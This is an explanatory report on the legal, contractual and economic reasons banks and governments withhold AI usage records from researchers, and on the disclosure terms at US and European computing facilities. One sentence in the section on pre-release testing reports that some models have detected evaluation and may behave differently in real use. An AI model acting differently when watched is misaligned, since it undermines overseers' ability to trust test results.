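# Commercial and national-interest restrictions on disclosing AI inputs and outputs to research bodies

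## The records at issue and who holds them

Businesses and government agencies now use AI systems for part of their daily work. Researchers who study the risks of these systems want to see the inputs and outputs, because they show how the systems behave when something depends on the result. Businesses often decline because these records contain trade secrets and customers' data, and agencies may decline for reasons of national interest.

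Inputs are whatever a user gives an AI system, including typed requests (prompts), files, data and code. Outputs are whatever the system returns, including text, code, results and tool calls, which are instructions for other software to do something such as search a database or send a message. Usage records are stored inputs and outputs, along with details such as the time, the account and the tools used.

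A bank might give its loan applications to an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The agent would collect missing papers, check the figures and draft a recommendation for a loan officer, who would make the decision. Real banks use similar agents. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at the Canadian-American bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. At DBS, Singapore's largest bank, agents turn annual reports, industry research and internal records into the first draft of a credit memo. *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* (finews.asia) reports that the bank is extending them to about 1,500 managers after a pilot with 150 employees.

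A researcher wants to know how often agents of this kind make errors that harm people. The agent might misread a payslip, causing the bank to reject a creditworthy applicant, or overlook a debt, causing the bank to lend a family more than they can repay. The agent's work on one loan file produces the following records.

| Record | In the loan file | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bank's standing instructions to the agent and the officer's request | The bank, plus any outside company that processes the request and stores a copy |
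| Attached data | Payslips, accounts, credit history, internal notes on the client | The same, and the applicant has some of the originals |
| Output | The draft recommendation and the reasons given for it | The same, though only the bank has the version the officer corrected |
| Tool calls | Queries to a credit bureau, a property register or the bank's own database | Whoever runs the agent's software, if it logs them; each outside service has its own side of the exchange |
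| Later outcome | Repayment, default, a complaint, a lawsuit | The bank for loans it made; otherwise the applicant, a court or a regulator |

Only the bank can put all of this together, and even the bank will have trouble with the last row. A default may take years to appear, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so no later event proves the refusal wrong. This difficulty is not limited to lending. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dolin and colleagues, who say that the correct answers needed to check a system in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Rao and colleagues wrote the paper for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre.

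The records a researcher needs depend on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), guidance from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that inputs and outputs may be enough to test whether a system has discriminated unlawfully. The agency's example of the privacy risk is a loan system, where such a test might require applicants' personal data. Finding out why an agent went wrong takes more than inputs and outputs. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports a simulated study that varied how much access an organisation had to an agent whose model it did not own. Monitoring the outputs could flag a risky action, but reconstructing the cause depended on step-by-step traces, control over the model version and support from the vendor. A simulation can't give a failure rate for real banks, but this one is a reason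 to ask for tool calls and version details as well as the final memo.

### From the developer to the loan desk

Several companies may be involved in providing the model to the loan officer. A developer trains the model, and a host runs it on servers and takes requests. An application provider builds the product that people use, such as the loan agent. The bank is the user. "Vendor" commonly means the company that supplies the model or hosts it for customers, so a vendor may be the developer, the host or both.

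*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) shows how companies combine or divide these roles. OpenAI fills the first three for ChatGPT. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the moment of use, that the training stage did not have this separation of roles. The company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and neither is the person asking the question.

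Stein and colleagues sort the information that arises after release into three types, and each has a different usual source.

Integration and usage information covers how models get into products, which companies build on them and which industries adopt them. Hosts can usually supply it, for example as the volume of requests by industry or region. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product: the purpose of a request, how much the system uses tools, and the conversations themselves. It normally comes from application providers. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects. Outside sources, such as incident reports, surveys of the people affected and economic statistics, tend to be more useful for this than company data.

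To calculate the error rate, the researcher needs records from different holders. Hosts could help to estimate how much lending work passes through AI agents. The application provider or the bank could show what the agents wrote. Evidence of harm comes from borrowers, complaints and courts. A rate requires both the total number of files and the number that led to harm, which is why Stein and colleagues ask for "interconnected" monitoring, in which somebody links the three sources.

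Their paper argues for a policy but reports no results from carrying it out, and it acknowledges drawbacks to its own list. Request volumes by industry may reveal gaps in the market to competitors. The tools an agent uses may be proprietary. People who knowingly share their conversations are not representative of everyone else. A company that must report misuse has a reason to look for less of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy as an obstacle to tracking usage, along with a lack of infrastructure for sharing what the records show and a lack of tools for learning about impacts from them.

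A company can be part of the chain and still see little of the data. The host receives and processes the bank's data, but its customers expect privacy from it. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, observe that developers do not know how people use their models unless a company further down the chain monitors that use and reports back. Logs may be spread across separate machines and services. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, and the bank may not know that those records exist.

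With open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, the bank can run the agent on its own hardware, so no outside host receives anything. Stein and colleagues expect such small, scattered hosts to make collection at scale difficult. Ansari, who rates his mechanisms on evidence from large commercial providers, likewise treats local use as a gap in coverage. By contrast, The Paypers' *Customers Bank signs multiyear AI deal with OpenAI* describes OpenAI staff working on site at a US bank, using its processes, data and institutional knowledge to build lending tools that OpenAI could later adapt and sell to other banks. Both companies may then know how the agent fails, and a researcher could ask either one.

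### Why tests before release do not replace the records

A researcher might instead test the agent before the bank starts using it. The researcher would then know the right answers, could repeat the trial and would not need to use customers' files.

A test result shows only how the system behaved under the test's conditions. Most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, and a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in actual use. Stein and colleagues add that connecting a system to other tools can expand its abilities in unpredictable ways. At the bank, the agent has to deal with badly scanned payslips, internal notes in house jargon and an officer who has forty files to clear in a morning.

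Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, setting, users and purpose that the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new evaluation. Suppose a tester finds errors in 2 of every 100 prepared loan files. Applying that figure to the bank would require knowing how closely the bank's files resemble the prepared ones and how often its officers catch mistakes, and both facts come from usage records.

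The CAISI report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, so it is a fair guide to the problems practitioners face. It does not measure how far test results diverge from real use, and nobody could measure that for a particular loan agent without the records in question.

### Who asks, and whose records they want

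A research body is an organisation that studies AI risk or hosts such study. The term covers public computing facilities, government testing institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), university groups and non-profit evaluators. These bodies start with very different levels of access. A computing facility may process a user's inputs on its own machines. By 2024, the UK and US institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release, whereas academics and other third parties often had only public sources, as Stein and colleagues report. An independent researcher is not employed or directed by the developer, the vendor or the user under study. A vendor's own analyst who studies the vendor's logs is therefore not independent, even if the work is excellent.

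The users fall into two groups. A commercial user, like the bank, is a business that uses a model or a research facility for its own products or operations. A user with a national mandate, such as a defence ministry, an intelligence agency or a state-backed laboratory, must put one country's interests first. Kevin Frazier argued in 2024 that users of both kinds might withhold their inputs and outputs from nationally funded AI research facilities. A defence contractor belongs partly to both groups, because it is a business whose government client may decide what it can disclose.

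A user withholding its records is different from a developer withholding facts about its model. Kalkar and colleagues use "upstream" for the developer's information (training data, test results, design documents, safeguards) and "downstream" for information from deployment and use (operating logs, complaints, evidence of how staff work with the system). People confuse the two partly because one company can hold both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

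The confusion matters when somebody proposes a remedy. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Both measures apply to developers, so neither obliges a bank to open its loan files. California's law of September 2026 creates an official designation for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, but does not require developers or the businesses that deploy AI to undergo a check.

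An organisation that uses an AI system sometimes seems unwilling to disclose records when it actually depends on the developer to supply them. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, which hampered later audits. An auditor who blamed the agency's secrecy would have pressed the agency rather than FAST.

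### Four reasons a record may be unavailable

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should disclose the gaps they encounter, including those that arise because information "does not exist or cannot or will not be released". Laws and contracts bind in different ways, so it helps to divide "cannot" in two, which gives four reasons for a gap: a law forbids disclosure, a contract forbids it, the holder chooses not to disclose, or no record was kept.

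The law can prevent a holder from disclosing records even when it is willing to. Pratt and Tanjaya, quoted by Rao and colleagues, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. A loan file is full of such data, but the bank might be able to disclose it if the applicant consented, if identifying details could be removed, or if the legislature changed the law. Official secrecy can also prevent a defence ministry from disclosing its files.

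The same passage from Pratt and Tanjaya mentions privacy commitments to business customers as a barrier to sharing. But a contract binds only its parties, and they can change it. If the vendor has promised the bank confidentiality, the researcher should write to the bank instead of the vendor, because the bank can release the vendor from the promise.

Often nothing forbids disclosure, but the holder prefers not to share the records. It may fear competitors, lawsuits or embarrassment. One participant in the CAISI workshops described incentives to shield "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". Payment, a legal duty or a safer method of sharing could change that preference. A holder may also describe a preference as a legal obstacle, so it helps to ask which statute or clause prevents disclosure.

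Sometimes no record exists. According to Kalkar and colleagues, organisations often never collect information about real use, even when a developer deploys its own system. In other cases, the contract includes a zero data retention term, under which the vendor does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI promises this in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to eligible customers of its API, the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. One exception is that OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Without the term, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company by default keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses.

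Zero data retention covers only the vendor's copy. Under it, an evaluator with an employee's access at OpenAI would have no stored loan conversations to read, because the company's own staff have none. The bank may still have the full conversations on its own systems. Data that the agent sent to an outside tool falls under that tool provider's retention policy, according to OpenAI's documentation. The vendor therefore has no record to give a researcher, while the bank may withhold its copy because of a law, a contract or its own choice. If the bank kept no log either, neither consent nor a court order can recover the conversations.

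## The argument that commercial and national users will hold back

The prediction that some users will withhold their records comes from a paper about what kind of organisation should study the risks of AI. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that governments should fund research into those risks before they write detailed rules, and that an international body should do the research. His model is car safety in the United States, where the process starts with insurers and local governments sending accident reports to two safety organisations. Engineers at those organisations use the reports to design crash tests, and regulators then update their standards.

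### From a national mandate to missing records

National research facilities lend scientists computing power and data that they could not afford themselves. Frazier examines two proposals of the time. State senator Scott Wiener presented CalCompute, a computing facility proposed in a California bill, as a way to "foster innovation for small businesses". The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was to be a federal facility for universities, government, industry and civil society. Its planning task force wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI research, and wanted $2.6 billion to start with and a little under $1 billion a year after that. Frazier expects that managers who must keep justifying such sums to Congress will favour inventions over the search for dangers.

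Facilities with these aims would admit businesses that are developing products and government bodies that serve one country. Frazier writes that commercial users "may not want to disclose certain inputs and outputs", and he says the same of users that must put their own nation first. He makes the point in one sentence and limits it to "certain" inputs and outputs, so a user could withhold its most sensitive prompts and disclose the rest.

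He adds that leaving information out could become normal if a facility depends on companies for money or participation, or leans too far towards commercial work. Researchers there would see less, as would researchers elsewhere who rely on what the facility releases. An international body that did only risk research would avoid this, because it would be "unconcerned with trade secrets and state secrets" and could publish its methods and findings more freely.

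Withheld records are only one of his reasons for wanting such a body. He also doubts that any single country could pay for enough computing power or hire enough experts, so his proposal could still be justified even if he were wrong about secrecy.

### How well the steps hold

A mandate to promote innovation does not by itself make users secretive. A university scientist who wants to publish has good reason to show her results, and NAIRR's planners had many such users in mind. The danger Frazier describes depends on how many users are businesses or national bodies and on what the facility can demand of them. His concern is stronger where a facility is short of money, because it is then less able to make demands. The California bill allowed CalCompute to take private donations, and he points out that donors could attach conditions. His claim is about bargaining power, and it can be checked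 against a facility's disclosure rules.

His one example is weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had noted that OpenAI withheld some information about GPT-4 when it released the model. But OpenAI was a developer describing its own product to the public, not a user of a public facility, and the dispute was not about what a bank or a ministry had typed into the model. In Kalkar and colleagues' terms, the missing information was upstream, while the records of a facility's users are downstream.

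Frazier could answer that the content matters less than OpenAI's sole discretion over what to reveal, which he stresses. A business with no duty to disclose has the same discretion and the same worries about competitors. That is a fair answer, but the example is then evidence of what companies do when no rule binds them, and a facility can write a binding rule. Frazier also agrees with the Institute that total public transparency would go too far, so even his preferred arrangement would withhold some material from the public.

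Frazier describes no facility where a few omissions have grown into a norm. Such a shift is plausible, because a company that discloses will notice when its competitors do not, and facilities competing for the same corporate users may relax their terms.

Frazier says that an international body would be free of secrets, but he also says that countries may not voluntarily give it data, expertise and other inputs. The United Kingdom might hold back because it wants its AI industry to grow. China, he writes, has cause to hold back because the United States has restricted its access to advanced processors. Without these inputs, the body could have very little to publish, even if it kept nothing secret.

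The two statements are compatible if he means different secrets in each. A body that sells nothing and defends no territory has no secrets of its own to protect, but its members and the companies it studies still do. A bank's loan files are equally confidential whether a national or an international institute asks for them. The bank may be warier of the international institute because its staff could include people from foreign competitors.

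Frazier offers a way round this. Once members have agreed on a narrow mission and specific experiments, they may share more, because they can be confident that their contributions will not directly serve another member's commercial or military aims. The bank might well show its agent's errors to an institute that builds no loan agents, but it would still want to know who could read the files and what the institute would publish. Frazier lists free publication among the benefits of an international body, but a nervous contributor will ask the body to give that up, at least for the underlying records.

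### CERN and the IPCC as models

Frazier compares two organisations to see what form the body might take. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, brings scientists together to work on shared machines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research that others have published and runs no laboratory.

CERN's founding convention limits it to pure science and keeps it out of military work. Each member state has one vote however much it pays, and several members closed their own physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. He doubts that countries would do the same for AI. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring European states with similar aims, and the results of particle collisions had little commercial or military value. CERN also produces its own collision data, so it needs nobody's permission to study them, whereas a body studying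 how AI behaves at work needs records that banks and ministries have produced.

A "CERN for AI" might also acquire secrets to protect. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage sketches a coalition of companies and countries that would build highly secure chips and data centres and agree on how to develop AI beyond human intelligence. Frazier's body would do only risk research, so the objection applies to it less, but he expects it to need AI companies to take part too.

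He finds the IPCC the more feasible model because it needs less money and suits a field whose researchers are scattered. Its procedure is thorough. For one part of the Fifth Assessment Report, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. But six or seven years usually pass between assessments, which would be far too long for AI. The IPCC is also poorly funded, and in 2017 the Trump administration withdrew about $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating budget.

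The IPCC model is the weaker of the two answers to withheld records, though. The IPCC reviews published literature, which doesn't include records that companies never released. Climate scientists can measure air temperature without asking a business for its files. An AI panel would have the same gaps in its evidence as the original researchers, although it could list them and say which mattered most.

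Frazier also recounts that American officials were reluctant to leave climate assessment to an organisation made up mainly of scientists. He expects similar reluctance over AI unless governments get some control over "the research inputs and outputs", which here means the research as a whole, not only users' prompts and results. He accepts this control because governments that take part are more likely to act on the findings, and the IPCC's first assessment helped to bring about the UN's climate convention. But governments with state secrets would then help to run a body that he describes as unconcerned with such secrets.

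### Why silence can look like guilt

A user has to decide whether disclosing to a research body, national or international, is worthwhile. Economists have studied a similar decision since the early 1980s, in markets where the seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. Their original result suggests that Frazier need not worry.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, so the seller does best to give the true number.

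The same thing could happen with loan agents. Suppose each bank's agent has a quality score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and customers value the agent of a bank that doesn't publish its records at the average score of all such banks. If no bank publishes, that average is 0.5, so the banks above 0.5 publish. The average of the others falls to 0.25, and the banks above 0.25 publish. This continues until only a bank with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

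Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity sold. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman can do no better than to disclose everything.

If usage records were as easy to describe and check as boxes of apples, a bank with a good agent would publish them quickly, and everyone would infer that a bank that did not had a worse one. But Grossman's result depends on the strict assumptions that the seller cannot lie and that describing and checking the product cost almost nothing. He acknowledges that these assumptions often fail, and gives the example of a doctor who could explain his work on ulcers only by putting the patient through years of medical training. Loan files full of in-house jargon and partly recorded phone calls present a milder version of that problem.

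Milgrom also assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In a variation, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. A research body with time to read only 200 of a bank's 20,000 loan files should therefore choose the 200 itself.

Customers may not need the records. Grossman shows that when quality is hard to describe, a seller can offer a guarantee against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down. The supplier of a loan agent could similarly promise to compensate a bank for specified errors. That might satisfy the bank, but it would give researchers no records to study. The guarantee would also cover only errors that somebody noticed, which leaves out most wrongly refused applicants.

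### What a cost of disclosure changes

Disclosure usually has costs for a firm. A bank, for example, would have to pay lawyers, remove applicants' names and accept that competitors might learn from its methods. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a 1983 finding by the accounting scholar Verrecchia that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a firm publishes it.

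The loan agents show how this works. Let publishing cost a bank *c*, measured on the same scale as quality. There will be some score, *t*, at which a bank is indifferent between publishing and silence. All the banks below *t* stay silent, so customers value a silent bank at their average, *t*/2. A bank at *t* that publishes gets its true value minus the cost, *t* − *c*. Indifference means that the two are equal:

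*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

Because every score is equally likely, 2*c* is also the share of banks that stay silent. Once *c* reaches 0.5, no bank publishes. At a cost of 0.2, the 40% of banks that score below 0.4 stay silent. A bank that scores 0.3 would have 0.1 left after publishing, but customers value it at 0.2 if it stays silent.

Customers can no longer conclude that a silent bank has a dreadful agent. They know only that its score is below 0.4.

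According to Richardson, Verrecchia added in 1990 that firms with more precise information publish more readily, because withholding it harms them more. Many banks lack precise information about their agents, because the evidence from repayments is late and incomplete. Suppose the banks could therefore demonstrate only scores between 0.25 and 0.75. With the cost still at 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.65, and 80% of the banks withhold their scores.

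### When nobody rewards good news

In all these models, the seller discloses because a buyer will pay more for quality. A research body usually pays nothing. If it publishes a paper in which the bank is one of thirty unnamed lenders, the bank wins no customers by disclosing, even if its agent is excellent.

Let *r* be the bank's reward for each unit of quality that outsiders credit to it. In the example so far, *r* was 1. For the bank at the threshold, *rt* − *c* now equals *rt*/2, so *t* = 2*c*/*r*. The table shows the share of banks that stay silent.

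| Reward for quality (*r*) | Cost of 0.01 | Cost of 0.05 | Cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no reward for disclosure, any positive cost, even an hour of a lawyer's time, is enough to make every bank refuse, whether its agent works well or badly. The average score among the banks that refuse is then 0.5, the same as the average for all banks, so the researcher learns nothing from a refusal about how well a bank's agent works.

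When customers are watching and disclosure costs the company little, the apple-box reasoning supports the common claim that a company that will not open its records must have something to hide. The reasoning does not apply when a company turns down an academic whose findings will not affect its sales.

A computing facility can also offer time on its machines. If it makes disclosure a condition of entry, a user with nothing to gain from good publicity will still disclose whenever the computing time is worth more than *c*. That holds whether or not the records are flattering, so the facility would receive failures as well as successes. The users who refuse would be those who stand to lose most by disclosing. A start-up might accept the condition while a defence ministry, which can buy its own computers, refuses it.

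Silence is even harder to interpret when outsiders do not know whether a record exists. Milgrom mentioned a version of this problem but left it for later work. Suppose publishing is free and good news earns the full reward, but a quarter of the banks kept no records, perhaps because they and their vendors delete everything after processing. A bank with bad records can then stay silent and be mistaken for a bank that kept none.

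The threshold for publishing is now one third. Two equally large groups of banks stay silent. The quarter without records have an average score of 0.5, and those with records but scores below one third average one sixth. Together they average one third, which is what a bank at the threshold would get by publishing. So a third of the banks with records withhold them, although publishing would cost them nothing. Requiring banks to say whether they have records would stop low scorers from passing as banks without records, and would not expose any loan files.

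### Private costs and shared benefits

A bank that publishes its AI agent's errors helps other banks avoid them. It also helps borrowers, including those who will never be its customers, but the bank alone bears the disadvantages of publishing.

In a hypothetical group of twenty banks, publishing records costs a bank 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to every bank, including itself. If all twenty publish, each gains 20 and pays 3, for a net gain of 17. A bank that withholds its records while the other nineteen publish gains 19, and a bank that publishes alone loses 2. Each bank does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but if they all withhold, none of them gains anything. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each bank would like to use the others' records without contributing its own.

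*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses similar reasoning to explain why AI companies may spend too little on safety. A company tends to neglect benefits to people outside its business, and competition makes this worse. All three authors worked at OpenAI and were writing about developers, but a bank that disclosed its loan records would likewise bear the costs while outsiders received much of the benefit.

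They also list what makes cooperation more likely: trust between the companies, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when the others do not, small gains from exploiting the others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. A research body could influence some of these. It might keep every bank's files sealed until all twenty had delivered theirs, so that no bank risked being the only one to disclose. It could also give the results only to the banks that took part, which would remove the reward for free riding but keep the results from the public.

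The problem disappears if the researchers would find an error that costs the bank more than 3, because the bank would then share its records out of self-interest. In Frazier's account of car safety, American insurers similarly paid for crash research once they realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims. A lender that loses money on bad loans has a comparable reason to want errors found, though it can hire its own analysts and keep what they learn. Wrongly refused applicants cost it less, because it never sees the repayments they would have made.

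### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A government may refuse an exchange that would benefit it because a rival would benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains. Suppose two states could share records of how their military AI agents fail, and the exchange would be worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival. If the first state cares only about its own gain, it agrees. If it subtracts the rival's gain in full, it gets −2 and refuses. If it subtracts only half the rival's gain, it gets 0.5 and agrees.

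Much therefore depends on who the other state is. Frazier reports that the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports to China, and that even friendly countries keep barriers between them. American law, for example, bars Japanese nationals from sensitive research that the US government sponsors. These cases concern equipment and staff, and none involves a government refusing to hand over its prompts or files. But they make it likely that governments would be at least as careful with those records.

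Safety information may be an exception. If an accident with a rival's AI system could spread across borders, helping the rival prevent it benefits both sides. Such an accident is the shared loss on the list by Askell and colleagues. But anyone who can learn from a log how a military agent failed can also learn what the ministry was using it for and how capable it was. A state would want to remove that information before sharing the log, and researchers might need it to understand the failure. Frazier's proposed assurance would have to address this conflict. In the example, even a state that counted the rival's gain in full would agree to disclose if an international body could keep that gain below 3.

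### How often users would refuse

Theory can explain why a bank or a ministry would refuse, but it cannot predict the refusal rate. The costs and rewards in the examples are illustrative, and the real ones will differ from user to user. Nobody could infer the reasons from a known rate either, because different costs and rewards can produce the same rate. For example, 40% of banks stay silent when the cost is 0.2 and they receive the full reward, and also when the cost is 0.05 and they receive a quarter of it.

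Frazier does not estimate how often users withhold either. He writes that users "may" withhold, and his paper gives no example of a facility's user doing so. Counting refusals would require records of both requests and answers, and would still miss researchers who never asked because they expected to be refused.

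## What public computing facilities require users to disclose

Facilities of the kind Frazier describes state their requirements for users in writing. The main American ones ask for a project description at the start and a report or publication at the end. They seldom ask for all the underlying data, and some let a company pay to keep most of its results private.

On a supercomputer, inputs are mostly data and code, while outputs are trained models, test results and simulations. A start-up might use a supercomputer to train an AI loan agent or to test it on old loan files. Once a bank runs the finished agent on its own systems, the facility receives no records of what the agent does. Even a strict disclosure rule at the facility would therefore cover how the agent was developed and tested, but not how it later treated borrowers.

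### Paying with results or with money

The US Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories, and outside scientists and companies can apply for time on them. In *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*, a talk about the supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, Martin (2025) says users must either publish significant scientific results or cover the facility's costs and "keep everything proprietary". However, the department's standard contracts don't let users who cover the costs keep everything proprietary.

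NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, has a different contract for each payment arrangement. Under the *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the user normally pays nothing. In return, the government gets unlimited rights in the technical data that the user produces or specifically uses in the project, apart from commercial software. It may copy the data, publish them and let others do the same. A company brings trade secrets to the centre at its own risk, because the agreement treats them as ordinary technical data however the company labels them.

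These terms grant rights to use both inputs and outputs, but the user has to deliver only the data listed in its proposal or an appendix, anything the centre's staff need for their work or safety, and a final report without trade secrets. The user must remove its other files when the project ends, so the government may have broad rights in files that it no longer holds.

Under NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), users pay the full cost but must still disclose some information. The project's title and scope are public. The user and the laboratory must agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data for public release, and the user must also deliver a final report that contains no trade secrets. The agreement does not define "meaningful", and the list covers only data generated during the work, so a start-up could include its agent's error rate and leave out the loan files it used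 as inputs.

The user can keep other data private by marking them as proprietary and removing them in time. The government and the laboratory may not disclose properly marked data to anyone else, but they can challenge the marking. Proprietary data must contain trade secrets developed at private expense. A log of embarrassing errors might not qualify, but the user could still remove the log when leaving the facility.

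The standard forms limit a company's bargaining power, because the laboratory can make only minor changes without the department's approval. But the forms direct users who need more flexibility to other contracts, such as cooperative research agreements, where a large company has more room to negotiate.

A programme called INCITE allocates up to 60% of the time on the department's largest open machines. Its policies for 2026 treat a project as proprietary if the user wants to keep the data or results generated by the project private (INCITE, 2024). Using confidential software or input data does not by itself make a project proprietary. A company could therefore test its agent on its own loan files, publish the error rate and avoid the fee, although it would have to check what rights its contract with the centre gave the government in those files.

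Applicants to public computing facilities may have to disclose proprietary information to reviewers. INCITE keeps proposals confidential but does not allow proprietary information in its online form. If reviewers need such information, the applicant must arrange a nondisclosure agreement with the programme's manager at least a month before the deadline. Between 5% and 10% of reviewers have come from industry. They sign confidentiality agreements and must declare conflicts of interest, but a company with close competitors may still hesitate.

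### What a fee for privacy does

The earlier example had a facility that offered computing time only to users who disclosed. Adding a paid route changes which results researchers see.

Suppose the computing time is worth 10 to each of three companies, private use costs 6, and the short public report costs nothing.

| Cost of publishing | Gain from publishing | Gain from paying the fee | Choice without a paid route | Choice with a paid route |
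|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Publish | Pay |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | Stay away | Pay |

The paid route attracts the company that would otherwise have stayed away, so researchers at least learn its project's title. But they lose the results of the company for which publishing costs 8. Only the company that loses least by publishing still publishes its results, and its agent may differ from the other companies' agents.

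A company may not have to pay the fee if it gets computing time through the department's ALCC programme, which supports projects that serve the department's mission. NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) covers all or part of the cost for American industrial users selected under the programme, and for some foreign ones. If the programme pays the whole fee, even the first company gains more by keeping its results private (10) than by disclosing them (8).

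### Government secrets and personal data

Users with a national mandate may never have to refuse disclosure, because governments can run secret work on closed machines, where an open facility's reporting rules do not apply. NERSC bans classified information from its systems, so a defence ministry could not bring its secret files there even if it paid. Martin lists three American machines of the largest class, and the fastest, El Capitan, serves the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

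NERSC also requires written approval, which it can refuse, before a user brings in personal or health information, export-controlled data or documents marked for official use only. The start-up with the loan files would need this approval on either route, unless it could remove the personal details first.

### The National AI Research Resource

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King et al., 2021), an early blueprint for NAIRR, considered only academic and non-profit research, although some people wanted commercial access. It also proposed subsidised computing for government agencies that contributed valuable data they had not released before. Agencies could have chosen which data to contribute.

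The pilot, which began in 2024, admitted a somewhat wider group. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists as eligible universities, non-profits, public agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Large banks are not on the list, so commercial secrecy is less of a problem for NAIRR than Frazier suggests.

The NAIRR Pilot's publication rule is stricter than the Department of Energy's. In its first call for projects, the pilot required all results to be "open and publishable". It posted each project's title, abstract and lead researcher's name, and expected two short updates and a three-page final report. Applicants who expected to create commercially valuable intellectual property had to approach the organisations supplying the computers, some of which could accommodate them outside the pilot's standard terms.

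Under later terms, listed in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, teams are also expected to make "all project products" public "to the extent possible". If products include test data and a model's answers, this comes closer to disclosure of inputs and outputs than anything in the NERSC contracts. But "to the extent possible" allows teams to withhold data for legal or commercial reasons. A separate part of the pilot, NAIRR Secure, develops protected systems for research on sensitive data. It helps researchers who already have permission to use such data, but does not oblige anyone else to provide the data.

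NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 the NSF, the US agency that funds science, announced an operations centre for it and said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead the centre with a $35 million award over five years. The announcement says the centre will coordinate suppliers and support users, but sets no disclosure terms. The pilot's open-results rule will bind users of the permanent resource only if it is explicitly carried over.

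### Europe's AI Factories

Businesses have a larger place in the European system. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs supercomputers with EU funding, has set up AI Factories to give AI developers computing time and technical help. According to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025), the industrial route may use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of time on the machines and is free for small AI companies and start-ups. Other companies may pay for what they use, but the source for this is Granted AI, a grant-listing website, which is weak evidence for an official price.

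EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three sizes of access on the industrial route. Playground gives beginners access within two working days. Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI, and Large Scale offers more, for up to a year. The science route is open to universities, public authorities and companies, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ, so a company could apply to either route.

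At NERSC, a company would pay a fee for privacy. A small company using the EuroHPC JU Playground for industrial work pays nothing, so how much it must reveal depends on the conditions attached to free access. EuroHPC JU gives Playground users a final-report form and the general access policy. The operator can learn from such a form whether a project succeeded without anyone receiving the company's files.

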